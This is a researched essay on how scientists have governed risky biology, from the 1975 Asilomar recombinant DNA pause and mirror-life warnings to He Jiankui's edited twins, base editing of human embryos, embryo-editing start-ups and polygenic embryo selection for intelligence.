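According to Time's *Doomsday*, Berg was shocked to find that some scientists who wrote asking for plasmids were planning the same tumour-virus experiment he had given up. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked everyone to defer two types of experiment. The first gave bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. The second linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They admitted they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and called for an international meeting early the next year. Many scientists objected to the halt, but it was universally observed, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies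 and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended. The scientists were experts on genes, but most were not experts on epidemics. When Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, asked which members of one panel had handled microbes that cause epidemics, they admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted the pause to end without the strict rules the panel proposed.

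Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, helped break the deadlock by promoting biological containment, in which laboratories would use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory and plasmids that could not easily move to other bacteria. An escape would then do harm only if both the laboratory's barriers and the weakening failed. On the third evening, lawyers frightened the scientists with talk of lawsuits and government regulation. The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement, and the meeting approved it just before lunch the next day, with four or five people voting against.

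*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk and change as people learned more. The table simplifies their scheme.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Laboratory | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes | Lab coats, no eating or smoking | Ordinary |
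| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes | No sucking up liquids by mouth, cabinets for work that makes spray | Ordinary until safer ones exist |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure below that outside | Weakened |
| High | Work that might create a severe danger to people or nature | Airlocks, showers, filtered or burned exhaust air | Weakened and rigorously tested |
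| Too high for now | Using toxin genes or DNA from very dangerous microbes | None adequate | None adequate |

### The 1976 guidelines and Cambridge

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had a new committee on recombinant DNA. It met the day after Asilomar and adopted the statement as interim rules. NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976, which defined four levels of laboratory, P1 to P4, and also graded the bacteria. In the middle grade, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the added DNA outside the laboratory's special conditions. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so around 10,000 might still do so. This is one reason the scientists at Asilomar had been wary of large volumes.

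That same month, people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began arguing over Harvard's plan to build a P3 laboratory. Biologists testified on both sides before the city council, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked why residents had not had a say. In July the council called for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, which it later extended. It also appointed a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field, who questioned experts for months. Early in 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few extra safeguards, and the council made these recommendations law.

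Many scientists had dreaded such a vote, but ordinary residents reached much the same conclusion as the experts at Asilomar. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) argues that local rules around Boston later helped the biotechnology industry rather than hindering it. The area now has the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world.

Evidence soon allowed looser rules. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, infection specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut microbe. NIH scientists then tested the original fear by putting the DNA of polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. NIH substantially relaxed the rules at the end of 1978. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports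 that most such experiments were by then unregulated and that good high schools taught them.

The national guidelines came five years after Pollack's telephone call. Parliament had taken 49 years to protect factory children effectively, although the harm was plainly visible. NIH also showed that it could adapt in both directions, tightening the rules when it knew little and loosening them when it knew more.

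### Why the scientists stopped

Recombinant DNA was still a small field in 1974. Its leading researchers knew one another and fitted into one chapel at Asilomar. They relied on colleagues for plasmids, so Berg could hear about a risky plan before anyone carried it out.

They also depended on the same few funders. NIH made the guidelines a condition of its grants. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that companies with no NIH money followed them voluntarily. In Europe, the molecular biologists' own organisation, EMBO, helped shape the rules, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025).

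Fear of outside intervention also mattered. Alexander Capron, a lawyer at Asilomar, told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers had warned the scientists that less sympathetic people would step in if they were not careful. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) thinks Asilomar's legacy is its model of scientists governing themselves, more than any particular rule. That model leaves out much of what happened, because the scientists were governing themselves under threat of legislation and with a funder ready to enforce the result.

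Little money was at stake, though more than most people at Asilomar knew. Stanford and the University of California had quietly applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that Berg was horrified to find out a few weeks before the meeting. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists came together to set biosafety standards at Asilomar* (2025), he kept quiet because the news would have made the exercise look like a way to make money from the patent, and would probably have wrecked it. In 1976 Boyer helped found Genentech to build a business on the technique. A pause proposed two years later would have had to overcome resistance from investors as well as impatient scientists.

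But the most important condition was probably that the scientists were giving up so little, since they deferred only two types of experiment and could expect to resume. With weakened bacteria, they could safely start again on a small scale and watch what happened. Asking people to stop is much harder when nobody can tell them what would let them start again, which is one difficulty with proposing a long pause in AI development.

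Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, doubted that another such meeting could settle later disputes, including the one over altering the genes of human embryos. By then, companies had money at stake, and opponents often disagreed about right and wrong as well as about safety. More evidence cannot settle what parents may choose for their children the way it can show whether a bacterium is dangerous.

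### What the agenda left out

Biologists in the activist group Science for the People sent the Asilomar meeting an open letter saying that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the technology alone, and that the halt should continue until the public had a part in the decision. The participants did not formally discuss the letter. They also did not discuss weapons or genetic changes to people. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, thinks the organisers had to keep such questions out because the meeting's purpose was to support voluntary controls that NIH had already decided on. Berg and Singer agree that the choice was deliberate, but say that time was short and these uses still seemed remote.

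That defence is fair for human genetics, which doctors could not yet alter, but much weaker for weapons. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, yet at the time of Asilomar it was setting up a huge secret weapons programme. Cobb writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in it. Soviet scientists later engineered antibiotic resistance into bacteria that cause diseases such as plague and anthrax, a far more dangerous version of the first type of experiment in Berg's letter. Jacobsen (2026), in *From the Page*, describes a secret meeting in the village of Obolensk in November 1989 where scientists and officers discussed genetically modified weapons meant to kill millions of Americans.

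So the claim that everyone observed the pause is true only of open science. Talking about weapons at Asilomar would hardly have stopped a government that was already breaking a treaty. But the rules depended on researchers who published their work and needed grants, and the Soviet programme gave its scientists secret laboratories and military funding. Imperiale and Casadevall credit the convention with keeping the world safe from biological warfare, noting no documented case of one state attacking another with a biological agent since it came into force in 1975. The convention did not stop the Soviet Union from preparing for such a war, and it still has no system of inspections.

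### Was there ever any danger?

Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented harm to public health. Most of those experiments took place after NIH had relaxed the rules, so the early precautions probably don't explain the safety record. If spliced bacteria were generally dangerous, relaxing the rules should have led to accidents. Berg himself concluded that the people who had seen no risk were right, and Imperiale and Casadevall call the fears "greatly overstated".

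The pause therefore probably prevented no disaster. Fredrickson, who issued the 1976 guidelines as director of NIH, argues that this should not count against Asilomar, because nobody could have known it then. He has a point, even allowing for his own role. People were afraid to do the experiments that would have settled the question, and a few months' delay followed by a few years of inconvenient rules was a small sacrifice for finding out more safely.

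But the biologists' success is also weaker evidence of readiness than it looks, because they showed that they could stop, but their containment never had to hold back an organism that could cause an epidemic. Other laboratories of the period did have such organisms, and in 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox that she had probably caught from a laboratory on the floor below.

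### Mirror bacteria

About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting. They discussed topics ranging from AI in biology to Indigenous rights, and Cobb reports that they could not agree on a joint position. They published 27 separate appeals, each supported by at least a tenth of those present. Several concerned specific dangers, including one that did not exist in 1975.

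Many molecules of life come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" amino acids, and their DNA with "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Enzymes and immune systems recognise molecules largely by shape, so they might fail to detect or break down such a bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It could use less of the available food, but it might still spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

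In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror life. An accompanying 299-page technical report judged that the ability to do so was at least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Several of the scientists had once hoped to create mirror life themselves. UNIAN's *Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі* reports that they opposed making mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, without strong evidence of safety. They also asked funders to refuse such projects, but supported work on individual mirror molecules, which could be used to make long-lasting medicines.

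The danger from mirror bacteria is still theoretical. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British government science advisers are unsure how dangerous such a bacterium would be, because the reversed shapes that hide it from the immune system might also make it worse at infecting cells. It also reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 of possibly catastrophic consequences, and that specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the problem.

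Governments have been slower. In early October 2026, *The Economist* was still urging them to limit funding for work that leads directly to mirror organisms, according to MK's *Учёные приблизились к созданию очень опасных искусственных организмов* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* reports that a US government document mentions mirror organisms and that Trump and Xi were supposed to discuss a ban in September, but reports no agreement.

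With mirror organisms, scientists have again raised the alarm before there is much money involved. But they cannot copy Asilomar's method of starting with small experiments and relaxing the rules as evidence comes in. The research organisation RAND, in a strategy summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warns that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. RAND therefore wants action before any mirror organism exists, and says this action must include China, which had no scientists at Asilomar in 1975.

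It is also easier to give up something nobody can do yet. Berg's colleagues put off experiments they could have started the same week, while researchers on mirror life have so far given up a distant goal. The harder decision may be whether to build a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machine cells use to build proteins. Companies would have good reason to want one because it could make mirror medicines much cheaper to produce, but it would also bring scientists much closer to creating a living mirror cell.

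## Editing the genes of human embryos, 2018 to 2026

Paul Berg doubted that another Asilomar could settle whether to alter the genes of human embryos, but scientists still tried to agree on a rule. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that any clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. He Jiankui ignored this statement, and his first two edited children were born less than three years after the summit. Several American companies are now trying to develop embryo editing.

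### How the editors work and how they go wrong

CRISPR-Cas9, which researchers turned into an editing tool in 2012, uses a short guide RNA to lead the Cas9 enzyme to a matching DNA sequence, where the enzyme cuts both strands. *A hit for base editing* explains that the cell usually rejoins the ends by an error-prone process that adds or removes a few DNA letters at random. Cells read genes three letters at a time, so gaining or losing one or two letters garbles everything after the cut and usually disables the gene. This makes CRISPR good at disabling genes. Writing a particular new sequence is harder because the cell has to copy it from a template that researchers supply, and it often fails to do so.

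Embryos are especially bad at repairing a cut through both strands of DNA. *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations* (Jerabek, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which up to half of the cells gained or lost a chromosome or part of one.

Base editing avoids cutting both strands of the DNA. A base editor joins a weakened Cas9, which nicks only one strand, to a second enzyme that chemically changes a single letter on the other strand. One common version turns an A into a molecule that the cell reads as a G. The nick makes the cell more likely to rebuild the nicked strand to match the new letter. Base editors can make only certain one-letter changes, but many inherited diseases come from a single wrong letter.

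Both tools sometimes edit the wrong place, because a guide RNA can bind to a sequence that differs from the target by a few letters. They can also produce a mosaic, an embryo in which only some cells carry the change. One reason is that a fertilised egg copies its DNA before it divides, so for a while it has four copies of most genes instead of two. An editor that arrives during that time may change some copies and miss others, which then end up in different cells. Testing can't rule out a mosaic, because doctors can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo. They take these from the part that becomes the placenta, and the cells that will become the child may be different.

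### He Jiankui and the CCR5 gene

He chose a gene called CCR5, which makes a protein that most strains of HIV need to enter immune cells. According to *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection*, some people, mainly of European descent, inherit a version that lacks 32 letters of DNA and doesn't work. One such copy slows the disease, and two make infection much less likely, though some strains can still enter through another protein. He recruited couples in which the father had HIV, and injected CRISPR into the eggs just after the sperm. Twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, were born in the autumn of 2018.

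Neither girl got the natural 32-letter deletion. *Gene-edited babies* reports that Lulu had one normal copy of CCR5 and one that had lost 15 letters. Since 15 is a multiple of three, the rest of that copy stayed readable, and nobody knew whether the shortened protein still worked. Even if it didn't, her normal copy would have left her open to infection. Nana had changes in both copies, but these were also new to medicine. The article also notes that He's samples of Nana's cord blood, umbilical cord and placenta showed no normal CCR5, although one would expect a little of her mother's tissue to get into them. He did not explain how his team collected and analysed the samples, so outsiders could not confirm the result.

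The girls did not need the edit. According to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, HIV specialists immediately pointed out that doctors already had ways to stop a father from infecting his child. But China barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so He was offering these couples something they could not legally get elsewhere in the country, which is a poor basis for free consent. His consent form also described the project as developing an AIDS vaccine, which did little to prepare parents for a permanent change to their children's DNA.

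Nobody with the authority to stop He Jiankui got an honest account of his plan. He forged ethics papers and blood tests to get round the ban, according to KFF Health News' *Scientist Who Caused Global Upheaval Over Genetically Edited Babies Sentenced In China*. The court found that he had even deceived doctors into unknowingly implanting the edited embryos (South China Morning Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*).

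He announced the births in November 2018, expecting praise, and met almost universal condemnation. On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, according to China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). He pleaded guilty, and two colleagues got shorter sentences, one of them suspended. The court also confirmed that a second woman had given birth to a third edited child. The authorities banned He from reproductive medicine for life, according to MIT Technology Review.

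The twins are now about eight. The lack of reported problems is weak evidence that embryo editing is safe, because only three children have been born from edited embryos, the public knows little about their health, and some kinds of harm would not appear for decades. Some people still take it as a sign of safety, the biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha says in Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

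### Why the 2015 statement did not stop him

The summit's organisers could not punish anyone. After Asilomar, researchers had to follow the rules to get NIH funding, and they depended on one another for plasmids. By 2018 anyone could order the ingredients for CRISPR cheaply, and fertility clinics worldwide had the equipment to inject an egg. China had regulations against what He Jiankui was doing. The court found that he knew this, according to China Daily, and he evaded them with forged documents.

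The norm was also conditional. In 2017 a report from the US National Academies described circumstances in which a trial of heritable editing might be acceptable, and He later said that this report had given him a green light, according to *Are we mapping a path to CRISPR babies?* by the Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group that opposes all heritable editing. The group complains that leading scientists criticised He for acting too soon rather than for acting at all. His excuse was weak, since the report envisaged editing only where parents had no reasonable alternative. Still, the group has a point, because a rule that forbids editing only until it is safe leaves room for an ambitious scientist to decide for himself that the time has come. But a complete ban might not have stopped He, who was willing to forge his paperwork.

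In 1971 one worried telephone call made Berg reconsider. Several American scientists heard about He's plans before the births, and some tried and failed to talk him out of them, but none raised a public alarm. *Addressing Conflicts of Interest and Conflicts of Commitment in Public Advocacy* notes that it is still unclear how much support He had from scientists and institutions. China changed its law fairly quickly, with an amendment making it a crime to implant an edited embryo that took effect in March 2021, a little over two years after the announcement.

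### Base editing in human embryos

On 1 June 2026, Jerabek and colleagues at Dieter Egli's laboratory at Columbia University and elsewhere posted a comparison of the two tools at the same sites in human embryos. None of the embryos was meant for a pregnancy. The team edited PCSK9, a gene whose loss lowers cholesterol, and HBG1 and HBG2, two genes that lie next to each other. A one-letter change near HBG1 and HBG2 keeps the body making fetal haemoglobin in adulthood, which eases sickle cell disease. The researchers chose these genes because others had already studied them closely, not to treat anyone.

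CRISPR did serious damage. In 23 cells, the team mapped 25 chromosome breaks to the target sites. In more than a third of the tests for large deletions, there was no DNA to copy, perhaps because the whole stretch was missing. By contrast, none of 117 base-edited cells had a break in either targeted chromosome.

Base editing still had problems. Of 77 cells from 13 embryos, 61% had the PCSK9 edit in both copies of the gene, 23% in one copy and 16% in neither. Seven of the nine embryos that the team could check for mosaicism were mosaics. With the guide RNA for the HBG genes, the editor also changed 11 of 14 suspected wrong sites, and the worst of these showed the edit in about 37% of the DNA sequenced. With the PCSK9 guide, it changed one wrong site, less than 1% of the time. None of the 19 embryos injected with RNA instructions for making the editor got past the first few divisions, but about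 a third of those injected with the finished protein did.

Jerabek and colleagues called clinical use premature. Some news reports were more enthusiastic, and The Hastings Center's *Off Target* complained that this coverage, published before any peer review, made the technology look safer than the evidence supported. The complaint turned out to be fair. The preprint had reported no large deletions after base editing, but when *Nature* published the study on 9 September, Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Study Shows Limits of “Precise” Gene Editing in Human Embryos* stated that large chromosomal deletions had occurred, though much less often than with CRISPR. It also reported that in some experiments the edit had reached every cell of the embryo. Egli concluded that doctors could not currently use the method safely. The correction took about three months, which is quick, but a couple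 who had relied on the preprint to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in June would have learned of the deletions about three months into the pregnancy.

A second group, Bower, Orsi and colleagues (2026), got cleaner results when they switched off a gene to find out what it does in early embryos (*Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*). They found no missing pieces of chromosome in 23 samples, and stray edits at rates of 0.15% or less at ten sites where such edits were likely. But 48% of their samples had the intended edit in only one copy of the gene, or in only some cells. With a good guide RNA, researchers can apparently keep stray edits rare. Getting the same edit into every cell looks harder, and Jerabek and colleagues think it will require acting within about 5 to 12 hours of fertilisation, before the egg copies its DNA.

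Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that American academic laboratories had observed a "gentleman's agreement" that limited embryo editing, and that the Columbia work "opens the floodgates". Researchers in China, however, had been base editing embryos in the laboratory since 2017. Saha says that real safety involves the birth and long-term follow-up of a child. Laboratory experiments can reveal an editor's faults but cannot rule them all out, so the first real test of its safety will always be on a person.

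### Disease and enhancement

The best case for editing is a severe disease caused by one faulty gene. Most couples at risk can already avoid passing on such a disease by testing their IVF embryos and implanting a healthy one. Editing is the only way to have a healthy child related to both parents when every embryo would inherit the disease, for example when each parent has two faulty copies of the gene. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* cites a 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, which estimated that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States are to such couples. But a 2020 report by American and British scientific academies estimated that there might be up to 200 such couples in India for the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease.

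In NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, Cathy Tie, who runs the start-up Origin Genomics, points instead to the hundreds of millions of people with inherited diseases. She is counting everyone who is ill, which is a different group from the couples who have no option besides editing. Some other families can try to select an embryo without the mutation but may not succeed. NPR interviewed Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who have donated embryos to Origin and invested in it. Nicole has a mutation that causes growths in the gut, which can turn into cancer, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. Each of the couple's embryos has an even chance of not inheriting the mutation. With three embryos, there is still a one in eight chance that all of them carry it, and a healthy embryo doesn't always lead to a birth. After several rounds of IVF, the Ezras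 got one healthy embryo but lost the pregnancy.

Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises another start-up, Preventive, thinks editing could eventually help women who produce few embryos. If doctors could repair the affected ones, these patients might need fewer rounds of IVF. But doctors would have to edit within hours of fertilization, and they cannot test an embryo until about day five. Unless testing could come first, clinics would have to edit every embryo, including healthy ones that would not benefit.

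Enhancement would have far more customers than disease prevention. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, the biologist Max Berry argued that editing offers little benefit against disease because so few couples need it, and he stated on one slide that germline modification is only for enhancement. Fyodor Urnov, who studies gene editing at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that the companies are "really in the business of embryo — and thus ultimately baby — improvement". Berry favours the technology and Urnov distrusts the companies, but they agree that the demand is for enhancement. Tie insists that Origin is interested only in health, but when an interviewer asked whether she would always oppose enhancement, she paused and said the technology was not ready for it, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2026).

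Some supporters want enhancement because they fear AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped found the group behind the Berkeley meeting, told Undark that he thinks AI is pretty likely to destroy the world, and hopes a more intelligent generation would have a better chance of preventing it. But a child conceived with edited genes in 2028 would not finish university until about 2050, and people who fear superintelligence usually expect it well before then.

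### Editing many variants at once

Heart disease, depression and intelligence each depend on many DNA variants with small effects, so changing any of these traits much would take many edits. In 2025 the geneticist Peter Visscher and three colleagues published an analysis in *Nature* of what such editing might do if it worked. They calculated that changing a fairly small number of variants could in theory greatly reduce a person's risk of coronary artery disease, Alzheimer's disease, diabetes, schizophrenia and major depression. They thought the technology might become feasible within about three decades.

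The large gains follow from the usual way of modelling these diseases. Everyone has a liability, which is the sum of many genetic and environmental influences. Liability follows a bell curve, and people fall ill if theirs is above a threshold. If 5% of people get a disease, the threshold is about 1.64 standard deviations above the average. Now suppose, for illustration, that a set of edits lowers someone's expected liability by one standard deviation:

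risk after editing = P(Z > 1.64 + 1) ≈ 0.4%

Here Z is a random draw from a standard bell curve. The risk falls about twelvefold because the people above the illness threshold are in the thin tail of the curve, and a modest shift moves most of that tail below the threshold.

Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell replied in *Nature* that editing embryos against disease was unsafe and unproven. Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. Large population studies identify variants associated with a disease, but neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so the identified variant may not be the cause, and editing it would then achieve nothing. The model also adds up the effects of variants that few people, if any, have ever had all at once. Most of the data come from people of European descent. A variant that protects against one disease can also make another worse. People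 who lack the CCR5 protein, for example, seem more likely to become seriously ill from West Nile virus. Visscher and his colleagues acknowledged this kind of trade-off and warned that unequal access could widen health inequalities.

Today's editors also fail far too often to make ten edits reliably in the same cell. In the Columbia preprint, 61% of cells had the PCSK9 edit in both copies of the gene. If ten edits each succeeded that often and independently, only 0.61¹⁰, or about 0.7%, of cells would have all ten. The real share would be higher, because successes probably cluster in cells that take up more of the editor. But even an editor that worked 95% of the time would leave about 40% of cells missing at least one edit if the edits were independent.

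### The companies and the American rule

At least four start-ups have shown an interest in editing embryos.

| Company | What it says it wants | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventive | To find out whether new editors can safely correct severe genetic conditions | Doing research in San Francisco |
| Manhattan Genomics | To end genetic disease | Closed in March 2026 after a conflict between its founders |
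| Origin Genomics | To prevent severe, well-understood diseases | Testing editors on stem cells from donated embryos in New York |
| Bootstrap Bio | To make genetic technology as common as glasses, including for intelligence | Reported to have ambitions to edit embryos |

Tie co-founded Manhattan Genomics and then started Origin. As of November 2025, neither Manhattan nor Preventive had disclosed which diseases it would work on (Palmgren, 2025, *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing*). Manhattan's scientific contributors included a prominent IVF doctor and two primate researchers (Mullin, 2025, *A New Startup Wants to Edit Human Embryos*).

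None of them can legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States. For about a decade, Congress's yearly spending bills have included a rider that forbids the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to consider any clinical study involving edited embryos. Trials need the FDA's permission, so they cannot legally happen. Congress has to renew the rider every year, and Manhattan Genomics campaigned to revise it.

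The rider does not restrict private laboratory research. A separate rule bars federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos, so the government has given up the kind of influence NIH had in the 1970s. Universities usually put privately funded embryo work through ethical review, but Scientific American reports that no law requires them to. Patents provide another check, because the Broad Institute, which licenses base editing and other CRISPR technologies, forbids its licensees to use them to make heritable changes to people.

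American law cannot stop a company from going abroad. Preventive was considering work outside the country, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, according to a newspaper report cited by Undark. A founder of Bootstrap Bio has talked about testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras. Origin says it will operate only in the United States.

### Ten more years, or research in the open?

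In May 2025 the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). The three groups, which represent researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy, estimated that the research needed to understand the risks fully would take much more than a decade. They know the technology well, but they also have an interest in a moratorium, since a scandal over edited babies could damage the market for treating living patients. After the June preprint, the stem cell biologist Paul Knoepfler also called for a temporary moratorium (Knoepfler, 2026, *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*).

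Smith and Hunt (2026) restated the case in August in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*. They argue that there is little medical need, safety remains unproven, and no properly inclusive public debate has resolved the questions of eugenics, inequality and global rules. The claim about need is convincing for the United States and weaker for places where sickle cell disease is common, though few affected couples there can afford IVF, let alone editing. Better technology could address the safety concern more easily than the social ones. Ben Hurlbut imagines a parent who has suffered racial discrimination and could change a future child's skin colour. The parent might find the idea abhorrent and still feel obliged to do it. Perfect safety would increase that pressure by making refusal harder to justify.

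The companies answer that somebody has to do the research and that it is better done openly. Tie argues that private firms are needed because rules and a lack of funding hold universities back. She promises independent oversight and transparency, and says that if editing can be shown to be safe, it would be unethical not to pursue it. This argument reflects a real danger. Alta Charo, a bioethicist who advises governments and companies, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the law is loosest. Parents as desperate as the Ezras might well use such clinics.

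But a moratorium on pregnancies does not prevent open research, and both Origin and Preventive are already doing theirs under the American rule. The companies have a better complaint about how Congress wrote that rule. Because the FDA may not look at proposals, it cannot say what evidence would be good enough, so researchers who are willing to wait have no standard to meet. An agency that could examine proposals and refuse them would give careful companies a reason to stay, but it would do little about careless ones, and the public has to rely on the companies' own claims to tell which are careful. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist who thinks editing might one day be safe enough for a few rare diseases, worries that Origin itself is moving too fast and giving families false hope.

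It is even less clear how anyone would recognise the "broad societal consensus" that the 2015 summit demanded. In a 2020 Pew survey, majorities in all 20 countries approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would otherwise be born with. In 16 of them, majorities also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology.

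## Choosing embryos for intelligence

Parents in the United States cannot legally have a child from an edited embryo, but they can pay a company to rank their embryos by predicted intelligence. Choosing an embryo does not change its DNA, so the rule that blocks trials of embryo editing does not apply. Britain bans choosing embryos for physical or mental traits, according to Exame (2026).

Genomic Prediction began selling polygenic embryo tests in 2019. In 2021 it announced the first baby selected with one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. The company advertised forecasts of diseases such as diabetes and schizophrenia, but its newer rivals Nucleus Genomics and Herasight also predict intelligence. *Optimized Offspring* (D'Agostino, 2026) puts the price of Nucleus's package, including IVF, at about $40,000. Another company, Orchid, charges $2,500 an embryo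 on top of IVF, which starts at around $15,000 a cycle.

### How a score ranks embryos

To build a polygenic score for intelligence, researchers need DNA and test results from several hundred thousand people. At each place where people's DNA commonly differs, a computer checks whether people with one version do slightly better on the test than people with the other. The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* explains that this takes a great many ordinary regressions, followed by further regressions that shrink the results to make them predict better together. Each variant ends up with a weight, usually a tiny one. An embryo has zero, one or two copies of each variant, so its score is a simple sum:

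score = weight₁ × copies₁ + weight₂ × copies₂ + …

Nucleus's score uses about seven million genetic variants, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026). A laboratory reads the DNA in a few cells from each embryo, the company calculates the scores, and the parents decide which embryo to implant.

Scores predict less well among a couple's embryos because the embryos are full siblings. A score can predict differences between families partly because parents who pass on certain variants also tend to provide better schools or more money. Siblings share those advantages, and the genetic differences between them come almost entirely from chance, according to King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict*. So only comparisons between siblings show what parents could gain by choosing. The historian Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis,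 says the latest score for years of education accounts for about 15% of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings.

### Fourteen points or seven

The average benefit of choosing the top-scoring embryo depends on how many embryos there are and how much their scores differ:

expected gain = expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws × standard deviation of the score among siblings

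The expected maximum is how far above the mean the highest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve falls on average. It is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The standard deviation measures how widely the siblings' predicted IQs spread, in IQ points.

On 18 September 2026 Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, announced a new set of models called Vitruvian and said that its intelligence model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports what the company's white paper claims. The expected gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring embryo is 14.3 points in a batch of ten and 10.8 in a batch of five. The bell curve is symmetrical, so the lowest embryo should be as far below average as the highest is above it, and each gap is twice the gain. Both gaps imply the same standard deviation:

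14.3 ÷ (2 × 1.54) ≈ 10.8 ÷ (2 × 1.16) ≈ 4.65 points

Choosing the best embryo instead of an average one therefore adds about 7 points with ten embryos and 5 with five. The white paper gives the same figures. The 14 points in the announcement is the gain over the lowest-scoring embryo, which no parents deliberately choose.

The standard deviation also fits the white paper's claim that the score accounts for about 19% of the variation in ability among siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the population. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a common estimate, the standard deviation among siblings is about 10.6 points. Multiplying this by the square root of 0.19 gives 4.6. Nucleus's numbers are therefore consistent, and the dispute should be about whether the 19% is right.

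Even if it is right, the score is a poor predictor of any particular child's intelligence. By these figures, the top-scoring embryo of five would become the cleverest a little under 40% of the time, compared with 20% if the parents chose at random. In a batch of ten, the lowest-scoring embryo would become cleverer than the highest-scoring one about one time in seven.

### Why the estimate has doubled since 2019

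In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in the journal *Cell* that choosing the best of five embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points, and choosing the best of ten about 3. These gains imply that the embryos' predicted IQs have a standard deviation of about 2 points. The formula is the same, but the score Karavani's team studied predicted much less. Gain rises with the square root of the variation a score accounts for, so a score has to account for roughly five times as much variation to raise the standard deviation from 2 points to 4.65.

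Some of this improvement comes from more data and better statistics, and some comes from correcting for luck in test results. Nucleus checked its score against the results of a short verbal and numerical reasoning test taken by about 40,000 siblings in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. Luck affects people's results on a short test, which makes any predictor look worse than it is. Nucleus adjusted for this to estimate how well its score predicts underlying ability.

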